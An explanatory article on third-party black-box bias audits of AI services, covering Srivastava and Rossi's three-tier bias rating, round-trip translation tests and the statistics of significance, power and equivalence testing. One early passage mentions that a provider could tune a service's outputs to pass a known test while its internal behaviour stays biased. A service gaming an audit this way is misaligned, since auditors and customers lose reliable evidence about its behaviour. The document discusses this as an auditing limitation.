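# Auditing Black-Box AI Services for Bias and Rating Them by How They Behave

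## What an outsider can learn about bias from inputs and outputs

*Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services* (Srivastava and Rossi, 2018) starts with the example of a startup that wants to build an application that publishes a user's English post in several other languages. The startup has no translation system of its own, so it will pay for either Google Translate or Yandex Translate. Its developer can look up each service's price and the languages it covers, but not whether it tends to change references to women into references to men. She also cannot inspect the training data for clues, because Google and Yandex keep their data and models private. Srivastava and Rossi propose that someone outside both companies test the translators by sending in text and examining the output. The tester would then publish one of three ratings, depending on whether a translator adds bias, follows the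 skew of its input or evens it out.

In November 2017, Srivastava and Rossi had both translators translate "He is a Nurse. She is a Optician." into eight languages and back into English. Both genders survived translation through French. Google returned "That nurse. It's an Optic." from Turkish, and both translators returned a female nurse and a male optician from Hindi. Turkish and Hindi use the same third-person pronoun for men and women, so the gender is lost and the translator has to guess it when translating back into English. The developer can see all this without access to either model, but she can't tell from one text whether the swap is a pattern. That takes an audit, a systematic assessment against criteria that the auditor fixes beforehand.

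### What black-box access gives and hides

A *service* is an AI system that a provider offers through an interface, such as a translator, a sentiment scorer or a tool that screens job applicants. The customer is often another developer, who builds the service into a product and sells the product. *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that this customer has to trust the provider's documentation and takes on the provider's risks. For example, if a translator swaps genders, an application built on it will too.

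An auditor with *black-box access* can send a service chosen inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see the model or its training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car, and fuller access to also inspecting every component. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe three other kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the provider's own test results.

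Cen and Alur are fairly optimistic about what an auditor can learn from outside. They treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit, and they think it is better than access to the training data in one respect, because the same data can produce many different models, while a query shows how the system on sale behaves. Casper and colleagues emphasize the limits of black-box access. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor picks. The auditor also can't separate the model from a filter placed in front of it. A service can pass a simple test for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and a provider who knows the test can adjust the outputs on exactly the cases it covers.

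Most of these losses look tolerable for an audit of bias. The auditor can see from the outputs whether a translator drops women from a text. Black-box access mostly leaves open why it drops them, whether anybody intended it and how to repair it. It is more worrying that a provider could adjust to the test, which is one reason to want an auditor who holds test data that the provider has never seen.

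The startup could do the testing itself, but then every other customer would have to do the same, each at its own expense. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) lists query costs and rate limits among the reasons why thorough audits of language-model services are often infeasible. The provider could do the testing instead, but it would be reporting on its own service. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for suppliers' declarations about AI services, includes good questions for the supplier to answer about whether it checked each dataset for bias, what method it used, and what it did about the results.

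This is the case for a *third-party auditor*. In Cen and Alur's terms, an internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit, an external auditor works under contract to it, and a third-party auditor has neither tie. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can all be third-party auditors. The rating agency that Srivastava and Rossi propose is independent of both provider and customer, and has its own test data. Later work by Srivastava and colleagues takes the nutrition label as its model. American food manufacturers label their own products under a regulator's rules, whereas the independent tester would issue the label for an AI service. The same worry arises outside the study of bias. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal on the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, describes outsiders as forced to choose between taking the companies at their word and piecing together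 unreliable signals.

### Biased compared with what?

A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as gender or race, on which unequal treatment is a concern. In *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the institute has since replaced, Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) noted that US federal law prohibits discrimination on several such grounds, including gender, age and religion. They also warned that deleting the attribute from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a system can infer it from other information, such as browsing history. So a service is still worth testing for gender bias even if its provider says it never receives anyone's gender.

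A *distribution* lists the share of each value of the attribute, and the shares add up to one. Srivastava and Rossi use three values for gender in a text, "he", "she" and "other", so a text with equal numbers of "he" and "she" has the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0). The *baseline distribution* is the one the auditor declares unbiased, and bias is a departure from it. In ordinary statistics, bias is usually a departure from a true value, as when a thermometer reads two degrees high. But a chief executive in a made-up sentence has no true gender, so the auditor has to supply the standard.

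In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sends a service 100 sentences about American chief executives, 20 with "she" and 80 with "he", and the service returns 33 with "she".

| Declared baseline | "She" expected | "She" in the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 33 | 17 too few |
| Women's share of US chief executives, 2025 | 33 | 33 | none |
| Shares in the input | 20 | 33 | 13 too many |

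The service and its output are the same in every row. Only the baseline changes, and with it the service goes from biased against women to unbiased to biased in their favour. (The 33% is the real share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.)

Researchers disagree about which baseline to use, and sometimes one study uses two. Srivastava and Rossi first explain bias as a failure to represent the real world, as when an image collection has a smaller share of women engineers than the profession does. But in their experiments, they count an even split of "he" and "she" as unbiased for every occupation. In the United States, women are 87.3% of registered nurses and 20.3% of software developers, so an even split is far from the real proportions in both jobs.

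*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) gives the usual argument for equal shares over proportional ones, which is that they counteract historical bias and give under-represented groups visibility. Using real-world shares addresses a different concern, that the auditor is blaming the service for the state of the labour market. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) found that Google Translate used female pronouns 11.76% of the time, averaged over occupations and languages, and compared its output with US employment figures. Female pronouns did not become more common in occupations with more women, so the labour market did not explain the low average well. An auditor who uses real-world shares must also choose which country's statistics to use. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*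 (2020) compares Google Translate's output with both Hungarian and American statistics.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. That is above all three candidate baselines, which are women's share of the country's chief executives (33.0%), their share of its residents (49.8%), and an equal split (50%). The choice of baseline therefore changes the size of the skew here, but not its direction.

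Comparing a model's output with population shares often gives a different verdict from comparing it with equal shares. In a larger experiment on race, religion and sexual orientation, Zheng and colleagues scored the models' characters against the population of each country, then scored the same characters against equal shares. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of the comparisons changed from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse, depending on how large a departure the researchers tolerated.

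Zheng and colleagues favour population shares for this kind of fiction. They argue that workforce shares result from schooling, promotion and discrimination, and that an accurate count of them doesn't show that invented characters should match. An auditor who wants a match, perhaps for a workforce simulation, has to say so and defend it. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They measure 1.5 million generated worker profiles against employment figures but call those figures a description, not an ideal. Zheng and colleagues object to equal shares because the result depends on how finely the categories are divided. Splitting one religion into two denominations raises its members' combined share even if the membership hasn't changed. That objection seems right, but it matters much less for gender, which most audits measure with two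 main values that are nearly equal in the population.

### Three different questions

Even after the auditor declares a baseline, the question "is the service biased?" is ambiguous. It could be about the mix of people in the output, who gets the good outcomes, or how the output changes when someone edits one word of the input.

**Does the output's mix of attribute values differ from the baseline?** This test suits services whose output mentions people, such as translators and story generators. The auditor counts the values and compares the shares, as in the table above. However, counting ignores which person has which value. In the Hindi example, the input and output each had one "he" and one "she". The distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both, so counting doesn't reveal that the nurse and the optician have both changed gender.

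**Do groups get the favourable output at different rates?** Here the groups are defined by an attribute of the people whose data go in, and the output is a decision or a score. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the favourable output. If a screening service shortlists 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.45 and 0.30, and the gap is 0.15. Auditors usually allow some gap, but this service would fail if the tolerance were 0.05.

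New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, relies on the same kind of data. Auditors report each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group (0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, for the women here). Neither figure accounts for qualifications, so if the men in this pool had more relevant experience, the gap would partly reflect that.

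A *paired-input test* sends two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and compares the outputs. For example, an auditor submits a CV under the name John, then the same CV under the name Mary. If the service reliably shortlists John and rejects Mary, the name caused the difference, because nothing else varied. Researchers have found such differences in many sentiment scorers. Srivastava and colleagues class these tests under individual fairness, which concerns the treatment of similar individuals, whereas the parity gap is a measure of group fairness.

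A service can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose the auditor resubmits the 100 women's CVs under men's names and every decision stays the same. The service passes the paired-input test, but the 15-point gap remains. The service may favour applicants who live near the workplace or had higher pay before, and in this pool more of those applicants may be men. Schwartz and colleagues mention both kinds of data in connection with hiring tools.

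The reverse can happen as well. Given 100 pairs of CVs, a service might shortlist only the woman's version in ten pairs, only the man's version in ten others, and treat both versions alike in each of the remaining 80. The gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates is then zero, even though the name changed the outcome in 20 pairs.

### When a difference is more than chance

An auditor sees only a sample of a service's outputs. A service that writes "she" half the time in the long run will rarely do so in exactly 50 of 100 sentences, just as a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100. If the service always gives the same answer to the same sentence, the chance variation comes from which sentences the auditor happened to draw. A *significance test* measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as far from the baseline as the one observed.

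The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here the claim that the service's long-run output matches the baseline. If the baseline is equal shares and the null hypothesis is true, the count of "she" in 100 independent sentences falls between 40 and 60 in about 96 audits out of 100. A count at least as lopsided as 33 turns up in fewer than one audit in a thousand. An auditor who counts 33 therefore rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant.

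An auditor usually tests at the 5% level, rejecting the null hypothesis only if chance would produce a result that extreme at most 5% of the time. A test at this level will wrongly flag up to one in twenty unbiased services. Srivastava and Rossi use this level with the chi-squared test, which compares the counts of all the values at once.

Cen and Alur liken the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the service complies with the rule, the auditor carries the burden of proof, and the provider has an incentive to hand over as little evidence as possible. The auditor can instead presume that the service does not comply and leave the provider to show otherwise. The rules under Local Law 144 call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption. Cen and Alur think this omission is a defect, because a significance test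 can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm one. If the presumption is compliance and the hiring tool does comply, no amount of data will make the audit reliably significant.

A result that falls short of significance does not show that a service is unbiased. Three "she" in nine sentences is almost the same share as 33 in 100, but a service with a perfectly even mix would give a result at least that lopsided in about half of all nine-sentence samples. A test on nine sentences has very little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists.

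## The two-step test and its three ratings

A significance test can show that a translator's output departs from the baseline, but the departure may come from the customer's text. If a text describes nine men and one woman, an accurate translation will too, so it will depart from a baseline of equal shares. Srivastava and Rossi's two-step test separates bias the service adds from bias already in the input. The auditor sends balanced text first and skewed text second, then rates the service by whether the output is biased each time.

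### The decision tree

Before running the two-step test, the auditor declares an attribute, a baseline distribution, and one or more distributions that count as biased. For gender, the baseline is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the two biased distributions are (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0), where the numbers are the shares of "he", "she", and other.

1. The auditor sends input that matches the baseline. If the output is biased, the service is a *biased system* (BS), and the test ends there.
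2. If the output is unbiased, the auditor sends skewed input. If the output is biased this time, the service is a *data-sensitive biased system* (DSBS). If it is unbiased again, the service is an *unbiased compensating system* (UCS).

BS is the worst rating because the input can't explain the skew. A DSBS service adds no bias of its own, so a customer who balances the input can expect balanced output. Srivastava and Rossi rank UCS as the best of the three, though it's debatable whether a translation service should correct for bias in its user's text.

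The auditor tests balanced input first because skewed input alone can't show whether the service is biased. Suppose a translator changes every second "she" to "he". It turns 4 sentences with "he" and 36 with "she" into 22 and 18, which is close to even, so it seems to compensate for the skew. But it turns 20 of each into 30 and 10, which reveals the bias. Biased output from skewed input is also inconclusive, since the service may have added the bias or passed it on. An auditor who started with skewed input would therefore need a balanced test after either result, and the tree would have three tests instead of two.

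Starting with balanced input takes one test for a BS service and two for the others, while starting with skewed input always takes two, so the balanced-first order saves at most one test per service. In their experiment, Srivastava and Rossi sent both kinds of input through every combination of translator and language, so the order saved them no translations.

The tree can also give a DSBS rating to services that don't fit the rating's description. *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* (2019), a patent application on the same method, describes the output of a DSBS service as similar in distribution to its input. But the second step checks only whether the output is biased, not whether it leans the same way as the input. A service that passed the first step and then turned a text mostly about women into one mostly about men would still be rated DSBS.

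### Round-trip translation

An auditor can't easily count "he" and "she" in a translator's output if the output is in Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for both. Srivastava and Rossi get around this with *round-trip translation*, in which the same service translates an English text into a middle language and then back into English. The auditor can then compare input and output in English, and a user who can't read the middle language can also check the result.

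The drawback is that this tests two translations at once. In the nurse-and-optician example from November 2017, Google's Arabic text had separate pronouns for the man and the woman, but the English came back as "It is Nars. They are optics." The translation back into English lost the gender, whereas with Turkish the translation from English had already lost it. The returned English looks much the same in both cases, and so would the rating.

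Some errors don't show up in the returned English. Google translated "He is a Nurse" into French as "Il est une infirmière", with a masculine pronoun and the feminine word for nurse, and Yandex made the same mistake in Spanish. Both came back as "He is a nurse", so the test counted them as correct. The startup's application would publish the French and Spanish posts, so its readers would see mistakes that a developer relying on the round trip would miss.

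### The parts of the rating system

Srivastava and Rossi built their rating system from five modules. The *data generator* writes test texts that follow the declared distributions. Each text has two sentences so that it can include both genders, and each sentence pairs "He" or "She" with an occupation from a public list, as in "She is a Florist. He is a Gardener." In general, the generator writes as many sentences as the attribute has values worth testing, so a test on churches, mosques, temples and synagogues would use four.

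The *experiment design* module specifies what the service does with the texts, here the round trip. The *experiment executor* calls the service and collects the results, so it is subject to the provider's practical restrictions. Srivastava and Rossi had to choose translators whose security mechanisms allowed repeated calls in a short period, and to consider cost, supported languages and documentation.

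The *distribution analysis* module compares the output's shares with the declared ones. An auditor can choose a comparison method that suits the data, and Srivastava and Rossi used the chi-squared test from a public software library. The *rating and explanation* module then combines the comparisons into a rating for each middle language, and those ratings into an overall rating.

Only the round trip is specific to translation. An auditor could use the same sequence for a captioning service, but would need test images instead of sentences and a way to count men and women in the captions.

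### From counts to a rating

Srivastava and Rossi tested Google Translate and Yandex Translate through Arabic, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. For each translator and language, they generated three blocks of 20 texts, one balanced and two skewed. "Other" never appeared in the input but could in the output, for instance when a translator wrote "it" or dropped the pronoun. Each text needed two translations, which made 120 for each translator and language, and 1,920 in total.

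They compared the outputs with the declared distributions in two steps. The first step compared the balanced block's output with the two *biased* distributions, and the second compared the skewed blocks' outputs with the *unbiased* one. Each comparison used a two-sample chi-squared test at 95% confidence, which treats the declared distribution as if it were a second sample. Two distributions matched if the test found no significant difference, and a step counted as a match if at least one of its comparisons matched.

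For example, a made-up block of 20 texts has 40 sentences, so the balanced block contains 20 "he" and 20 "she", and the skewed ones contain 4 of one and 36 of the other. When both samples have the same size, the chi-squared statistic is the sum of (a − b)² / (a + b) over the values of the attribute, where a is the count in the output and b is the count in the declared distribution. With two values, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

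| Input ("he", "she") | Output ("he", "she") | Declared distribution | Chi-squared | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 23, 17 | biased: 36, 4 | 10.9 | no |
| 20, 20 | 23, 17 | biased: 4, 36 | 20.2 | no |
| 4, 36 | 8, 32 | unbiased: 20, 20 | 7.9 | no |
| 36, 4 | 35, 5 | unbiased: 20, 20 | 13.1 | no |

For the first row, the difference is 13 in each column, so the statistic is 169/59 plus 169/21, or about 10.9. The balanced block's output matches neither biased distribution, so the service is not BS. The skewed blocks' outputs don't match the unbiased distribution, so the service is not UCS either and is rated DSBS. Google's translations through Spanish, Srivastava and Rossi's own example, were rated DSBS for the same reasons.

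Because the first step compares the output with the biased distributions, an output can be far from the baseline and still pass. Suppose the balanced block comes back with 29 "he" and 11 "she". That differs significantly from 20 and 20 (4.27), but it also differs significantly from 36 and 4 (4.02), so the service isn't BS. A translator that removes every "he" and "she" also passes the first step, because its output resembles neither biased distribution. In the second step its output doesn't resemble the baseline, so it is rated DSBS, even though it doesn't follow anything in its input. *Assigning Bias Ratings to Services* describes bias more simply, as a departure from the baseline. By that definition, both translators would be BS.

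The rule that one match is enough also causes a problem. Srivastava and Rossi call it a worst-case rule, which is true of the first step, where resembling either biased distribution is enough for BS. Read literally, though, the rule makes the second step lenient. If the block that was mostly "she" had come back as 16 "he" and 24 "she", it would have matched the baseline (0.8), and that one match would make the service UCS even though the other skewed block came back at 35 and 5. An auditor who wanted the worst case in both steps would require every skewed block to match the baseline before awarding UCS.

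### The ratings of 2017

The full results were as follows.

| Middle language | Google Translate | Yandex Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | BS | DSBS |
| Russian | DSBS | DSBS |
| Italian | BS | DSBS |
| Spanish | DSBS | DSBS |
| Hindi | UCS | BS |
| Portuguese | DSBS | DSBS |
| French | DSBS | DSBS |
| Arabic | DSBS | DSBS |
| Overall | BS | BS |
| Overall, without Turkish and Hindi | BS | DSBS |

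A translator's overall rating is its worst rating in any language. Yandex is rated BS because of Hindi alone, and Google because of Turkish and Italian. Testing more languages can lower a service's overall rating but never raise it, which puts thoroughly tested translators at a disadvantage. Srivastava and Rossi mention voting as an attractive alternative when there are many distributions to compare. A majority vote across the eight languages would have given both translators a DSBS rating.

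The ratings for each language are more useful to the startup than the overall ratings, which don't distinguish between the two translators. The table would give the developer a reason to choose Yandex for Italian or Turkish and Google for Hindi, but no reason to prefer either for the other five languages. The ratings also leave out the direction of the bias. Google's BS rating for Turkish means that balanced text came back resembling one of the two biased distributions, but the table doesn't record whether men or women had become the majority.

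Srivastava and Rossi attribute the results for Turkish and Hindi to grammar. Both languages use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the pronoun doesn't show which one to use when the text is translated back into English. In an example from the European Commission, Google Translate turned a Turkish sentence that used the same pronoun for a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor, and she is a nurse."

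Hindi lacks gendered pronouns, so a translator working from Hindi has to guess the gender, but the grammar doesn't determine which gender it picks. Google and Yandex both had to guess, yet Google earned the best rating, UCS, and Yandex the worst. Google's UCS is less impressive than it looks. If the Hindi text has lost the gender, Google can't be detecting a skew and correcting it. Its guesses, based on the occupations, just came out close enough to even. Both translators also swapped the genders of the nurse and the optician in the Hindi test, an error that leaves the counts unchanged.

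Yandex's DSBS rating for Turkish is puzzling for a similar reason. The Turkish text doesn't contain the gender shares of the original input, so the translator can't follow them. The quirk in the matching rule is a likelier explanation, because an output with many sentences in the "other" column matches neither the biased distributions nor the baseline. In the nurse-and-optician example, Yandex returned one "she" and one sentence without a pronoun from Turkish. Neither translator returned a "he" or "she" from Arabic, and both are rated DSBS for Arabic. A DSBS rating in this table can therefore mean either that the translator preserved the input's genders or that it lost them.

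Italian has separate words for "he" and "she", so Google's BS rating there needs a different explanation. Srivastava and Rossi point out that Italian sentences don't need a subject. Once the translator has dropped the subject, it unsurprisingly can't restore the gender when translating back. They add that it shouldn't have dropped the gender when translating into Italian, as it did for some of the blocks. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because Spanish sentences can also omit the subject, and Google was rated DSBS for Spanish. The difference must come partly from how Google's system handled each language.

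Srivastava and Rossi call the ratings preliminary, a first check that the approach works. They write that a definitive rating would need all the languages a translator supports, other forms of text, other block sizes and several ways of comparing distributions. They tested two translators and one attribute, using one sentence pattern that is much simpler than what people usually translate. They counted only pronouns, although some languages also mark gender on the verb. The block size is probably the most serious limit, since 40 pronouns are few for a significance test.

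### What the journal version and the patents added

Srivastava and Rossi (2019) presented the same test again, for a different purpose, in *Rating AI systems for bias to promote trustable applications*, published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. When Srivastava and colleagues looked back on the work in 2023, they took the decision tree from this version, and it is the same as the 2018 tree. The 2019 paper presents ratings as a way to communicate the risk of bias to people who can't be expected to trust an AI system out of the box. It also gives a larger example, a chatbot whose rating an auditor could work out from the ratings of the services inside it.

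*Assigning Bias Ratings to Services*, filed in May 2018, adds a confidence score to each rating, showing how likely the rating is to be accurate. It also allows for grades within a rating, such as how many standard deviations a service lies from the average. Either addition would have helped with the table above, where a translator that barely failed the first step and one that changed "she" to "he" four times in five would both be rated simply BS.

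In the application, a third-party rating body decides what counts as biased, and it may or may not consult the providers and their customers. The definition is supposed to depend only on the type of input, such as text or images, and not on the service's task, which keeps ratings comparable across services. But ignoring the task is hard to defend when the same text might go to a translator, which should preserve the genders its user chose, or to a story generator, which has to assign them.

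The application gives an example that declares an even split unbiased and 20/80, 30/70, 40/60 and their mirror images biased. That list would not work with the 2018 matching rule. On 40 sentences, an output of 20 "he" and 20 "she" is not significantly different from 16 and 24, the counts for a 40/60 split (0.8). A perfectly even translator would therefore match a biased distribution and be rated BS. The 2018 experiment avoided this problem by declaring only very lopsided distributions biased. An auditor with a longer list should compare the output with the baseline directly.

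A second patent, *Generating representative unstructured data to test artificial intelligence services for bias* (Srivastava, Rossi and Mojsilovic, 2020), covers the test data. It adds a *bias context* to the declared distributions. This context describes the decision at stake, the people and attributes involved, the relevant regulations, and the place and period. For a hiring service under US law, for example, the context would include equal-opportunity rules, and the generator might fill a template to produce CVs for 15 applicants who differ in the protected attributes. For a bank, it could produce 15 loan applications. The baseline can also vary by attribute, with equal shares for gender and population shares for race.

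This is a clear improvement on florists and gardeners, because the test texts resemble what the service would receive in use. The patent is less consistent about what a good result is. Under its method, the auditor checks that a text with only male pronouns comes back with only male pronouns, and treats a change from 90% male pronouns to an even split as possible bias. Yet a service that produced that even split would be a candidate for UCS, the best rating in the two-step test.

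### Later round trips and the age of a rating

The ratings in the table describe Google Translate and Yandex Translate as they were in 2017, so they are too old to use for choosing a translator now. *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, 2026), a dissertation supervised by Srivastava, lists the 2018 paper on the two-step test and the paper's journal version among the statistical approaches that came before the group's causal methods.

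Researchers kept using round-trip translation after the experiment, and later results show how quickly such findings can go out of date. In *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, Barclay and Sami used DeepL to translate 56 sentences about software engineering into each of five languages and back into English. Every sentence began "As a software engineer, she", and none of the five languages (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian, Turkish and Indonesian) distinguishes "he" from "she". They repeated each translation 100 times, which gave 5,600 results per language.

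Of the 5,600 results from Indonesian, 5,595 had "he". From Turkish, only 38 had "he" and one had "she", while 4,353 had no pronoun and 753 had "you". On the scale of "he", "she" and other, more than 99% of the Turkish results would count as other. The choice of middle language therefore changes the pronouns almost completely, even when the translator and the sentences stay the same. Barclay and Sami sent no balanced text, so their counts can't produce one of the three ratings. But the same sentence often came back with different pronouns on different attempts, which shows a weakness in translating each text only once, as the 2017 experiment did.

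Barclay and Sami also had three sets of results for Finnish, from March, June and October 2023. "She" appeared 240 times in the first set, 244 times in the second and 3 times in the third. "He or she" did not appear in the first two sets but appeared 234 times in the third. They suspect that DeepL had added a rule to make its output more inclusive. A rating from June would have been out of date by October, and a customer could not have known without a new test.

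They hesitate to count "he" as evidence of bias, because English writers have long used it for a person of unknown gender, and a translator trained on older texts may do the same. This is a fair point when a sentence doesn't state its subject's gender, but it's less convincing when a round trip began with "she", because the translator lost a gender that the user's text had stated.

Barclay and Sami instead measure how much the pronoun varies. For each sentence, they take all pairs among its 100 translations, compute the share of pairs with different pronouns, and scale the result so that an even mix of all seven options scores 1. This measure was much more stable than the counts when DeepL changed. Between June and October, the sentences' scores had a correlation of 0.953, while the correlation for how often each sentence produced "she" was 0.055. But a translator that always writes "he"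 and one that always writes "she" both score 0, so the measure can't replace a comparison with a baseline.

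## How much data it takes to call an output biased

The rating can depend on which statistical test is used to compare an output with a baseline. Suppose a service receives text with 20 "he" and 20 "she" pronouns and returns 28 "he" and 12 "she". The kind of chi-squared test that Srivastava and Rossi used shows no significant difference between this output and an even split. A closely related chi-squared test does show one, and it is the better choice here.

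### A declared distribution is not a sample

Srivastava and Rossi's two-sample test suits two sets of counts that both vary by chance. Comparing counts of 28 and 12 with counts of 20 and 20 gives a statistic of 64/48 + 64/32, or about 3.33. That is below the two-category threshold of 3.84, so the output passes. Counts of 29 and 11 would give 4.27 and fail.

The one-sample test compares one set of counts with fixed shares. Its statistic is the sum of (O − E)² / E, where O is the observed count and E is the count that the declared shares predict. For counts of 28 and 12, the statistic is 64/20 + 64/20 = 6.4, well over the threshold. The test rejects 27 or more "he" (4.9 at 27) but passes 26 (3.6).

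The two tests give different results because only the two-sample test allows for sampling error in the 20/20 baseline. If the auditor had drawn those counts at random from a balanced source, each would typically be off from 20 by about three. But the auditor specified the baseline, so it has no sampling error, and allowing for some roughly halves the statistic.

The size of the imaginary sample is also arbitrary. Apache Commons' *ChiSquareTest.java*, from a later version of the library Srivastava and Rossi used, can compare samples of different sizes. Under its formula, an output of 27 and 13 passes against an imaginary sample of 20 and 20 (a chi-square statistic of 2.5) but fails against one of 20,000 and 20,000 (4.9), even though both imaginary samples are evenly split.

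Comparing outputs directly with the baseline changes ratings in both steps. A service that returns 28 and 12 from balanced input is rated BS under the one-sample test but goes on to the second step under the two-sample test. If it returns 28 and 12 from skewed input, it is rated DSBS under the one-sample test and UCS under the two-sample test.

### Categories that should be empty

The baseline for gender is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the expected count for "other" is zero and the one-sample formula would divide by zero. The Apache Commons code does not run the one-sample test in that case. This is reasonable, because if the declared share is exactly zero, a single "it" is enough to contradict the declaration without a test.

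The two-sample test does run, because it treats the zero as a count that could have been higher. An output of 18 "he", 17 "she" and 5 others scores 5.35, below the threshold of 5.99 for three categories, so it passes even though the translator lost the gender in one of every eight cases.

With the higher threshold, an extra mistake can also make a failing output pass. An output of 29 and 11 with no others fails, as above. If one "she" then turns into "it", the counts become 29, 10 and 1, and the output passes despite being worse, because its statistic of 5.986 is just below the threshold of 5.991.

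It seems better to test the balance of "he" and "she" and report lost pronouns (the "other" category) separately, against a limit the auditor sets in advance, than to ignore them. If the auditor ignored them, an output of 14 "he", 14 "she" and 12 others would look perfect.

Another option is to declare a small share for "other", such as 5%, but that takes more data. The chi-squared threshold is approximate, and *Lesson 16* of a Penn State statistics course gives the usual rule of thumb that each expected count should be at least 5. A 5% share therefore needs 100 pronouns. Even the 90/10 distribution in the 2018 experiment falls slightly short, since it predicts only 4 of the rarer pronoun in 40. For small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces the large-sample formula with a Bayesian test, which simulates the range of shares consistent with the counts.

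### Statistical power

With 40 independent pronouns and an even baseline, the two tests have the following statistical power, or chance of detecting each split.

| True long-run split | One-sample test | Two-sample test against 20/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 21% | 7% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 44% |
| 80/20 | 98% | 91% |

A service that really writes "he" 60% of the time would pass the two-sample test in 93 audits out of 100. A 70/30 service would pass about half the time, so two auditors who each ran the test once would disagree about half the time. The two-sample test is also stricter than its 5% significance level suggests. It would flag an even service in only 0.6% of audits, compared with 3.8% for the one-sample test.

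Auditors usually aim for 80% power. To detect a true 60/40 split, the one-sample test needs (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.1² pronouns, or about 194. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The standard deviation of a single pronoun is 0.5 under an even split and 0.49 under a 60/40 split, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of pronouns needed, so detecting a 55/45 split takes about 780.

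The two-sample test needs about 390 pronouns per sample when both samples are real, or about 320 if the auditor enters the declared shares as an equally large second sample. Even the smaller figure of 194 requires 97 two-sentence texts per block, but the 2018 experiment had 20.

Small samples are a common problem in this field. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, concluded that the datasets then used to measure specific biases were too small to identify any but the most egregious cases. For example, if a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, calling it biased with 95% confidence would take a dataset 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest available.

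Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of demographic parity gaps. They then trained neural networks to estimate those gaps from 4 to 100 queries, with different amounts of access and computing power. Data and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. Access helped more with detecting manipulated answers, so this finding doesn't settle the general argument about access, but it is encouraging for auditors who only want to measure a gap from outside.

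*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends that auditors choose the smallest effect they care about before they start, calculate the sample size needed to detect it, and report a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered. That advice concerns tests on a model's internal representations, but it applies equally well to counting pronouns in a model's outputs.

### Showing that a service is within tolerance

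A small sample can hide a real bias, while a very large one makes even trivial differences statistically significant. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends an *equivalence test*, in which the null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as a stated margin. A service passes only if the data rule out a disparity that large.

The auditor computes a confidence interval, which is a 90% interval for a test at the 5% level, and compares it with the tolerance band. The service passes if the interval lies entirely inside the band and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval straddles an edge, the verdict is "insufficient information". The table below applies this rule to translators, with a margin of 10 percentage points around an even split.

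| "He" in the output | 90% interval | Ordinary test against 50% | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 37% to 63% | not significant | insufficient information |
| 210 of 400 | 48% to 57% | not significant | pass |
| 232 of 400 | 54% to 62% | significant | insufficient information |
| 264 of 400 | 62% to 70% | significant | fail |
| 2,100 of 4,000 | 51% to 54% | significant | pass |

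With 40 pronouns, no output can pass, even one split 20/20. A service whose true split is even needs about 215 pronouns for an 80% chance of passing, and one whose true split is 55/45, which is still inside the band, needs about 610. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports the same pattern in audits that can stop early, where gaps near the tolerance often stayed inconclusive within a realistic number of queries.

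The choice of margin, like the choice of baseline, is a value judgement, and an auditor who makes it after seeing the data can reach almost any verdict. Huang and Hooker want auditors to fix the margin beforehand. They take theirs from insurance regulation, where Colorado's draft rules use a 5% price gap.

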